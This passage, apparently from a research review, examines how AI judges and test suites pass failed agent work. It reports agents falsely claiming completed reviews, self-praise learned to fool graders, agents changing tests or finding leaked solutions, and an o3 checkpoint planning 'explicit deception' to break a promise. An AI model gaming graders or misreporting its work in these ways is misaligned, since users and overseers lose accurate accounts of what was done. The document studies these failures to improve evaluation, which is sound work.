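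The models did better when they played a supervisor, who reads the tool calls and the customer's goal and looks first at whether the agent followed policy and resolved the task. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% had failed, but only 20.0% of the conversations the supervisor accepted had failed. The AUROC was 0.73, against 0.49 for the shopper. This is the best evidence that a well-informed judge can recognize failure even when the conversation is pleasant. The supervisor's results are less impressive on the 150 conversations that people rated, where about half of those it accepted had failed.

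The 0.73 is also higher than any figure in Advani's experiment, but Advani's 0.64 covers only false successes, while Bodhwani and colleagues included every kind of failure. Honest failures are easy to spot because the agent reports them. Newer judges and a better prompt may explain some of the difference, but a judge could reach 0.73 overall and still do much worse on runs where the agent's report is false.

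The supervisor was far more reliable for comparing agents than for grading single runs. Its average scores ranked 25 agent configurations in almost the same order as the benchmark's checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. Averaging over many conversations cancels many of a judge's mistakes, but reinforcement learning rewards each run based on the judge's verdict on that run alone.

### Self-praise as a learned habit

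When a judge's scores become the reward, models start to write what the judge scores highly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen Team, describes a model trained to predict what a terminal, website or app would return after an agent's action. A judge scored each prediction on five scales, and the model learned to add praise to the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The model was imitating environments, not reporting on its own work, but an agent could use the same phrase to claim a success it hadn't achieved.

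The Qwen Team responded with three changes. A program computed part of the reward, so wording could not influence that part. The judge had to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise there earned nothing. The judge also received only the prediction, without the reasoning that led to it, in case the reasoning also contained praise.

A similar habit appeared in *AdvancedIF* (2025), where a model being trained to follow instructions began writing "all instructions are followed" in its answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues trained models to answer science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of one model's answers for mentioning the criteria or saying that the answer was good. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, this model wrote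 that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas.

The habit probably started before reinforcement learning. The first model had learned from the answers of a larger model instructed to maximise its score on the criteria, and some of those answers may already have contained such claims. The second model had not learned from complete answers, and the search flagged only 1.7% of what it wrote. This fits the earlier finding that training exploits patterns the model already produces.

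Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge toward self-praising answers by adding half a point to their scores. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with and without this bonus.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the bonus | Trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
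| Following instructions | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

With the bonus, the model ended up worse than it had started. On the instruction task, exploitation began after 478 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues link such delays to how rarely a rewarded feature appears in good answers early in training, and self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones. Agents' success claims usually accompany good work, so training might well amplify them sooner.

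### Stronger judges and stricter instructions

Self-praise is fairly easy to stop. Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, but told it to give no credit for bare claims of correctness. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge had been able to grade the answers properly but hadn't done so the first time. *AdvancedIF* reports that adding criteria to check for oddities such as long self-evaluation fully solved the problem in its experiments.

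But a judge can spot self-praise by its wording, because a good answer doesn't need it. A false claim of success can have the same wording as a true one. "Your refund has been processed" is exactly what an honest agent should write after a refund that worked, so an instruction to penalise such sentences would punish true reports as well. The judge has to compare the sentence with the tool results. Advani's checklist included this comparison, but it didn't help much.

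*Gaming the Judge* tested a warning to the judge not to trust the agent's commentary. When the commentary included invented progress, the warning cut the rise in false positives from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Using more computation, by taking the majority of 32 verdicts instead of 4, also reduced the effect of a confident style on GPT-4o by about a third and that of invented progress by about a tenth.

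Hiding the commentary or giving a strong warning also lowered judges' acceptance of runs that had really succeeded by 10 to 20 points. The judges became stricter without getting much better at telling real progress from invented progress. In the payoff rule, both f and t fall, so honest reports of success lose some reward along with the false ones. Moon and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before grading. The "correct code" comment then lowered its accuracy on wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on programs without any comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

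It isn't clear how much a more capable judge would help. Moon and colleagues found no advantage for larger models, and GPT-4o was more easily misled than GPT-4o mini by comments that misdescribed the task. In the web experiments, models that were better at interpreting screenshots, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, did better than most. Nearly all of these judges are old, and the supervisor's results in GAUGE suggest that recent models do better when they are given the evidence and asked the right question.

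### A text classifier as the reward

Advani found that much simpler tools beat the judges at spotting false successes. One of them counts words and two-word phrases in a run and gives each a weight. On τ²-bench tasks not in its training data, it distinguished false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.849. A version based on decision trees reached 0.825, and a small neural network reached 0.827. If people can review only 10% of runs, the decision-tree version would show them 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, and the judge takes about four seconds.

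One worry is that the false-success labels come from phrases in closing messages, so a classifier could score well just by relearning those phrases. Advani tested this by hiding the 30 words and phrases most useful to the classifier, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939 on a random split of the data. A classifier trained on everything except the closing message still scored 0.924. Evidently, the earlier parts of a run also contain signs that the agent will falsely claim success.

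Developers could use such a classifier in training by taking points off any run it flags. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were true successes, but the penalty would hit only about one in twenty true successes because they are so common. At first, this penalty would be a far better incentive than scores from any of the judges.

The classifier probably wouldn't stay reliable, because it has learned which words and steps go with false success in existing runs, and an agent can change its words much more easily than it can learn to complete a difficult exchange. Small shifts in vocabulary already hurt the classifiers. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. The results on rewritten messages are more worrying. Advani reports that the decision-tree version labeled 10 of the 50 rewritten runs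 false successes, and counts these as errors. But all 50 had become false successes, so on that description the classifier was right about those 10 and missed the other 40.

Advani recommends the classifiers only for choosing which runs people should review, and didn't train an agent against one. A developer could keep retraining the classifier on the agent's latest runs, but that would require new labels showing which runs had really failed. If an end-state check can provide those labels, the developer could use the check itself in the reward.

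## How often automated graders pass failed work

Judges and test suites both pass some failed runs. The share of rewards that goes to failed runs depends on the grader's error rates and on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent completes 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a grader passes 95% of the successful runs and 5% of the failed ones. The grader then passes 95 successful runs and 45 failed ones, so about 32% of the rewards go to failed runs.

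| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Task not done | 45 | 855 | 900 |

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the grader passes, here 45 of 900, or 5%. This is f in the payoff rule.
- The *false-negative rate* is the share of successful runs that the grader fails, here 5 of 100, or 5%. This is 1 − t.
- *Precision* is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, here 95 of 140, or 68%.

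This grader is right about 95% of all runs, yet about 32% of the runs it rewards are failures, because failed runs outnumber successful ones nine to one. With a false-positive rate of 20%, it would pass 180 failures alongside the same 95 successes, and about 65% of the rewarded runs would be failures. In general, if a share w of the runs succeeds, the share of rewarded runs that are failures is

(1 − w)f / (wt + (1 − w)f).

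If half the runs succeed, a grader that passes 20% of failed runs gives 17% of its rewards to failures. If only one run in ten succeeds, the grader must pass fewer than about 1.2% of failed runs to keep that share below 10%. Wrong rewards therefore make up the largest share on hard tasks and early in training, when few runs succeed.

Published audits don't all measure the same thing. Many recheck only the runs that passed, which gives the grader's precision, the share of passed runs that actually succeeded. The false-positive rate is the share of actually failed runs that the grader passed, so calculating it also requires knowing how many runs failed in total.

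### Judges of computer-use agents

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs in which agents operated websites, Android apps, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs had failed. The judges received the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots. A harder subset of 284 runs, 70% of which had failed, came mostly from cases where the labellers had disagreed.

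| Judge | Failed runs passed, all | Successful runs failed, all | Failed runs passed, hard | Successful runs failed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 9.8% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

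Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the full set. If one run in ten succeeded and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 52% of the runs it rewarded would be failures. The figure for GPT-4o would be 74%. The hard subset has a deliberately high share of deceptive runs, so its results are a poor guide to ordinary error rates, but an agent trained against a judge may start to produce more such runs.

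In two thirds of their mistakes, the judges accepted an incomplete task. One such task required the agent to run "git status", a command that lists changes to a software project. Neither the command nor its output appeared in the terminal, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's narration.

When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the judges' verdicts changed, which fits the earlier findings on confident claims. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge regraded the same run with some randomness. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs.

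Training a judge helped more. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs where several strong judges had agreed, then trained it further on false successes. Its false-positive rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0% on the full set, and from 85.9% to 42.4% on the hard subset. However, it also failed 13.4% of successful runs, up from 1.1%. If one run in ten succeeded, failures would still receive 59% of rewards, down from 78%. Grading all 1,019 runs with the trained judge costs $1.36, compared with about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8.

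### Test suites

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and rechecked patches from the top 30 agents. About one in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares this audit with others and reports that the audit rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. These counts allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, the share of wrong patches that the original tests passed. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each would produce 15,000 patches, so about 3,960 would have failed the original tests. If every newly rejected patch was wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of about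 6,140 wrong patches, or 36%.

That figure may be too high, because stricter tests can also reject good work. Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests before reporting their results.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found far fewer grading mistakes on short contest programs. Of 216 corrected programs that had passed the benchmark's tests, only four failed a programming site's full hidden tests. The table compares this result with the others. Each percentage is the share of passed patches that failed a stricter check.

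| Benchmark and check | Source and date | Passed patches rechecked | Failed the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests | Yu and colleagues, March 2026 | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all the developers' tests | Reviewed by Wu and colleagues, November 2026 | 877 | 7.8% |
| TDD-Bench Verified, hidden tests, patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reviewed by Wu and colleagues, November 2026 | 229 | 21.8% |
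| TDD-Bench Verified, hidden tests, patches by GPT-4o | Reviewed by Wu and colleagues, November 2026 | 176 | 33.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, full hidden tests | *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, April 2026 | 216 | 1.9% |

Contest organisers design their tests to catch wrong solutions, which probably explains much of the low figure in the last row. The TDD-Bench patches had passed only tests that a model wrote for the task. Developers who need thousands of training tasks may want to generate tests this way, but they are still unreliable. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked generated test suites against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. The best system reproduced the original bug and its fix on 59.29% of tasks, but it also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21%.

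Experts can't always settle what counts as a mistake. In the audit of 877 patches, a further check flagged 260 for behaving differently from the reference solution. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

### Grading saved work a second time

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked recorded scores from Agents' Last Exam by rerunning the benchmark's graders. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks, each with its own grading script. They used 108 of these tasks. Five agents had attempted every task, and the benchmark had saved their trajectories and output files. The scripts could run offline for 97 of the tasks.

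Each agent had 15 to 24 recorded passes. On the second grading, 2 to 9 of these came out as failures, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes. Grading the same output five times always gave the same verdict, so random variation in the second grading doesn't explain the disagreements.

The second grading also gives a better test of the agents' reports. If an agent claims success but its recorded score is zero, either the agent or the grader could be wrong, so Sediqin and colleagues counted a false claim as confirmed only when the second grading reproduced the failure. They identified claims of success by searching the agents' closing messages for set patterns, and the results agreed well with human readers' judgments.

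| Agent | Confirmed false claims on 97 tasks | Claims with a concrete defect behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 |

A concrete defect could be a missing file or a wrong value in work the agent had reported as verified. Most of the other claims were milder, such as saying every check had passed when the agent's own numbers fell short of the required standard. A run counted as a success here only if it met the full standard, so some of these claims were about work that had earned partial credit.

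Some of the false claims came from runs that the benchmark had recorded as full passes. If those scores had been used as training rewards, they would have reinforced the false claims too.

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four of the study's checks. The other 65 were not necessarily wrong, since a pass could also fail a check because the trajectory showed no computation behind the answer or because the agent scored differently when it repeated the task. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes cleared the same checks, and the most common problem was a score that changed between runs.

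### Flaws in training environments

During training, grading flaws affect what the agent learns as well as its score. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such flaws in the training of coding agents whose reward came from running tests. In some runs, agents found information about the solution that they weren't supposed to have, or changed the tests. Before the researchers added defences, these shortcuts occurred at rates between 1.9% and 20.5%, depending on the type.

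In about 2.5% of the inspected tasks, the grader itself installed the correct fix before running the tests, so every failed attempt would pass, whatever the agent reported. This may do little harm in GRPO-style training, because a task produces no update when all attempts at it get the same score.

Some environments fail good work instead. If a project never finished building, or its tests need a network connection that is missing, every attempt can score zero. Du and colleagues reported setup failures separately from zero rewards and did not train on runs that ended in infrastructure failures. Those runs made up 2.4% to 7.1% of the total, depending on the software that managed the agent.

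### Passing a task by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns an empty response passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. These tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to change, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, slightly less than an agent that did nothing.

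An agent could also leave the database unchanged, tell the customer the change had gone through, and still pass, unless the task required particular information in its messages. Comparing databases works well for checking whether an agent made the right change, but on these tasks the right response depends mostly on what the agent says.

Seven of the ten benchmarks in the audit had flaws in how they judged outcomes. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, didn't isolate agents from its tests, so an agent could score 100% without completing any task. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, underestimated one agent's performance on browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

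Some of these problems have since been fixed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues revised CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. *SABER* (2025) corrected labelling errors and unclear policies in τ-bench to produce τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs users to a version without them. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, included many community fixes in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 2026.

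The scoring problem has lasted longer in τ²-Bench. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders published in November, found 23 tasks in the benchmark on which an agent that did nothing still earned full marks. On these tasks the database should stay the same, and the grader doesn't check the messages for any required information.

Newer audits also find that graders reject some correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rechecked runs recorded as failures and found that 21.7% of those on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, had acceptable answers. On OSWorld, 14.0% had valid solutions that the checks missed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer asked for the total cost of two remaining flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader failed the run because it checked for 1628. An agent trained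 on this task would lose reward for an accurate report.

A developer can fix a test that rejects correct solutions either by telling the agent what the test expects or by changing the test to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the revision of 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, favours changing the test, because the other fix gives away part of the solution.

### Why a measured error rate doesn't last

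Suppose a developer measures a judge's error rates once, on a sample of hand-labelled runs, then uses them to correct the success rates of new agents. The usual correction is

estimated success rate = (share of runs passed − f) / (t − f).

Correcting for a judge's measured error rates works only if those rates are the same for the new agent, but a judge's accuracy depends on what it reads. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% when runs went past 16 steps. The last few screenshots often don't show whether an agent finished a long task.

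Suppose a judge passes 95% of successful runs (t = 0.95) and 20% of failed runs (f = 0.2) in the original sample. A new agent succeeds in 40% of its runs, but its failed runs are longer and the judge passes 37% of them. The judge therefore passes 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 60.2% of the new agent's runs. The correction gives an estimated success rate of (0.602 − 0.2)/0.75 = 54%, well above the true 40%.

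Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general formula for this error. For an agent with true success rate θ, it is

error = (θ × change in t + (1 − θ) × change in f) / (t − f),

where t and f in the denominator are the original rates. In the example, t doesn't change and f rises by 0.17, so the error is 0.6 × 0.17/0.75, or about 14 points. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 points. It never put the agents in the right order in 250 repetitions, even though the original error rates were exactly right for the original sample.

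Judges can also be too strict on long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which GPT-4o recognised 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 36% among the longest. Length may not be the cause in either case, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks.

Training changes the agent, so it can change the grader's error rates even if the grader stays the same. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the agent's average attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. A judge tested on the shorter attempts would have been grading quite different material by the end of training.

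Rewards can also increase the share of failed runs that are of the kind the grader often passes. Suppose a judge passes 1% of failed runs in which the agent admits failure and 40% of those in which it claims success. If the agent claims success in half its failed runs, the overall false-positive rate is 20.5%. If training raises that share to 95%, the rate rises to about 38%, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of run hasn't changed.

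Based on the earlier figures, the flawed checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* accepted about 56% of the model's wrong answers before training and over 99% afterwards, assuming it passed every right answer. Training doesn't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of false passes stayed flat or fell.

Even without training, repeated attempts can slightly raise the share of passing work that is wrong. In the TDD-Bench experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using the results of the generated tests. Among patches that passed those tests, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

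### Auditing a grader before training

A developer can find a grader's worst faults with little effort by testing it on a few runs with known outcomes. Three runs are enough for a first pass on any task the agent can complete.

| Test run | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and writes nothing | Fail | The task can pass without any work |
| Does nothing but announces success | Fail | The closing message alone can earn a pass |
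| Follows the reference solution and reports it accurately | Pass | The task, its environment or its grader is broken |

If the grader fails the silent run but passes the one that claims success, the message caused the pass. If the grader is a judge, the developer should repeat the test with several wordings of the claim. A fourth run that does nothing and admits it would show whether the grader scores the false claim higher than the honest one.

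*Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. In the study's environment, 22 failed their own tests and 10 more produced no verdict. One environment didn't build. An agent training on those tasks could have solved them correctly and still received no reward.

A grader can get all three test runs right and still accept incomplete work. On the 72 terminal tasks that *Veritas* kept, the run that did nothing always failed. But the official tests accepted 44 of 133 test candidates on Terminal-Bench and 46 of 146 on a related science benchmark. The study made some of its candidates by cutting pieces out of the reference solution. A few cuts remove nothing important, so some of the acceptances may be correct, but runs that do most of the job are clearly harder to grade than runs that do none of it.

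People need to grade a random sample of the agent's own runs, preferably without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample should include both runs the grader passed and runs it failed. Suppose the grader passed 275 of 1,000 runs, and people check 100 passes and 100 failures. They find that 65 of the passes were wrong and 1 of the failures should have passed. That suggests about 179 wrong passes and 718 correct failures, so the estimated false-positive rate, the share of failed work that the grader passed, is 179/897, or 20%. People couldn't estimate this rate by checking only the passes, because they also need to know how many of the failures were correct.

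Small samples can't establish a very low error rate. If a grader correctly fails all of n randomly chosen failed runs, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 1.2% needed in the earlier example would take about 250 failed runs with no wrong passes. The reviewers should also be able to mark a run as uncertain, because experts often couldn't decide about the suspicious patches.

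The developer should keep checking the grader during training, using new samples from the current agent. Ameur and colleagues recommend choosing runs for human review at random with known probabilities, then using the human labels to correct the automatic scores. In their comparison of four agents, this kept the largest error below 0.3 points. They also warn against checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stopping once it looks decisive. In simulations with repeated checks, these intervals contained the true value at every check only 53.5% of the time. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so 99.5% of the time but were wider.

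## Evidence that training rewards produce false claims

Lenient graders reward false claims, and small models learn to bluff when researchers set the rewards to favour bluffing. It is harder to establish that rewards produced commercial agents' false claims, because developers publish little about how they grade training runs.

### Incomplete reviews reported as complete

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test how agents report work that is long but feasible. In each of its five tasks, an agent is asked to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. In one task, it has to judge whether a payments service of 221 files is ready for release, and in another, whether an appendix of 240 mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off. All the tools work, and the prompts don't pressure the agent to hide anything. The agent is also asked to explain how it scoped its review, so if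 it has read only half the files, it can say so.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched the tool results for lines that appear in only one file, and it counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one of that file's unique lines. Touching a file therefore required very little reading, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

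Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For each of these incomplete runs, a judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports.

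| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
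| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |

The models mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually left the gap out. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed there wasn't one. The three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, even though they came out after OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions on infeasible tasks.

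These rates come from demanding reviews and would be a poor estimate for agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the errors were hard to find. Although the agents that made false claims didn't miss the most defects, a false claim leaves the user with no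 reason to suspect that the review is unfinished.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave the same five tasks to six Claude and GPT models. In half of the 1,200 runs, they required the main agent to hand parts of the work to subagents, which are other agents it can start and direct. They prohibited this in the other half. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
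|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the work, so there were fewer gaps to misreport, but agents disclosed the remaining gaps less often. The drop in disclosure came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already misleading in more than 90% of their incomplete runs. The comparison is imperfect because the gaps that remain after delegation may be smaller and easier to overlook. The main agent may also be repeating what its subagents told it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this fault in Opus 5.

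### False claims in everyday use

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by selecting for it, so samples of ordinary work are a useful check. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. They counted claims that went further than the evidence as well as claims that the evidence contradicted, which is a broader standard than OverclaimBench's.

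In one case from the same collection of conversations, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. It had edited the code, but its records contained no evidence that the edit worked. When users noticed a problem like this and challenged the agent, resolving it took another 4.3 user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

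OpenAI's own figures are far lower. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to count several kinds of misreporting in ChatGPT conversations. The model could also read the assistant's private reasoning. These are the rates per 100,000 assistant messages.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
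| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The first rate is about one message in 390, while Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than one report in three. The two figures hardly conflict, because they count different things. Most chat messages don't report on a long piece of work, and Williams and colleagues left out coding-agent traffic, business accounts and conversations with attached files, where one would expect most work reports. Their figures are more useful for comparing models, but this also calls for caution, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

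Developers now also track false claims in agent work. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, and that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* also states that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

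In the third behaviour in the table, *calculator hacking*, the model uses the web browser to do a sum, then carries on as though it had looked something up. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) classes it as deceptive, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A reward for using the browser could easily produce this behaviour if the grader counted the calls without checking what they were for. But Williams and colleagues measure only how common the behaviour is, not which reward produced it.

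Their account also shows how such a habit can go unnoticed. Before releasing a model, a developer can have it respond to old conversations and count how often it misbehaves. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live product, and suspect that the main difference was in the software they used to generate the answers. When they applied the method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively, it did detect calculator hacking.

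### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Counting false claims doesn't show why a model makes them. If a model has learned to aim at whatever its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change how honest it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this prediction at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved partway through its reinforcement learning. The checkpoints had been trained only for capabilities, with no safety training, so they differ from the released o3.

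The researchers trained the belief about what the grader wants into the checkpoint, because a capable model may recognise the simpler method, stating it in a prompt, as a test. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the belief was true, and then trained the checkpoint to predict the text. The documents described what was rewarded but left out any AI models acting on it, because the checkpoint could have simply copied their behaviour.

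Each checkpoint came in two versions. One learned from documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned from documents that swapped these preferences. The conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may reasonably infer that its developers want the same thing. If the documents instead describe a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished at all costs, a model that follows its developers should become less honest.

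The main test was a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
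| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader over OpenAI's leadership by a wide margin. In one run it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, described its plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

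The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that graders reward honesty made it much less dishonest, while believing that they reward completion didn't make it more so. This is what one would expect of a model that already assumed graders care about completion. The early checkpoint had also broken its promise much more often before the documents than after either set, possibly because both sets brought honesty to mind. The experiment therefore shows that o3's beliefs about what the grader would reward had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promises later in training than earlier, but not that reinforcement learning taught it to break them.

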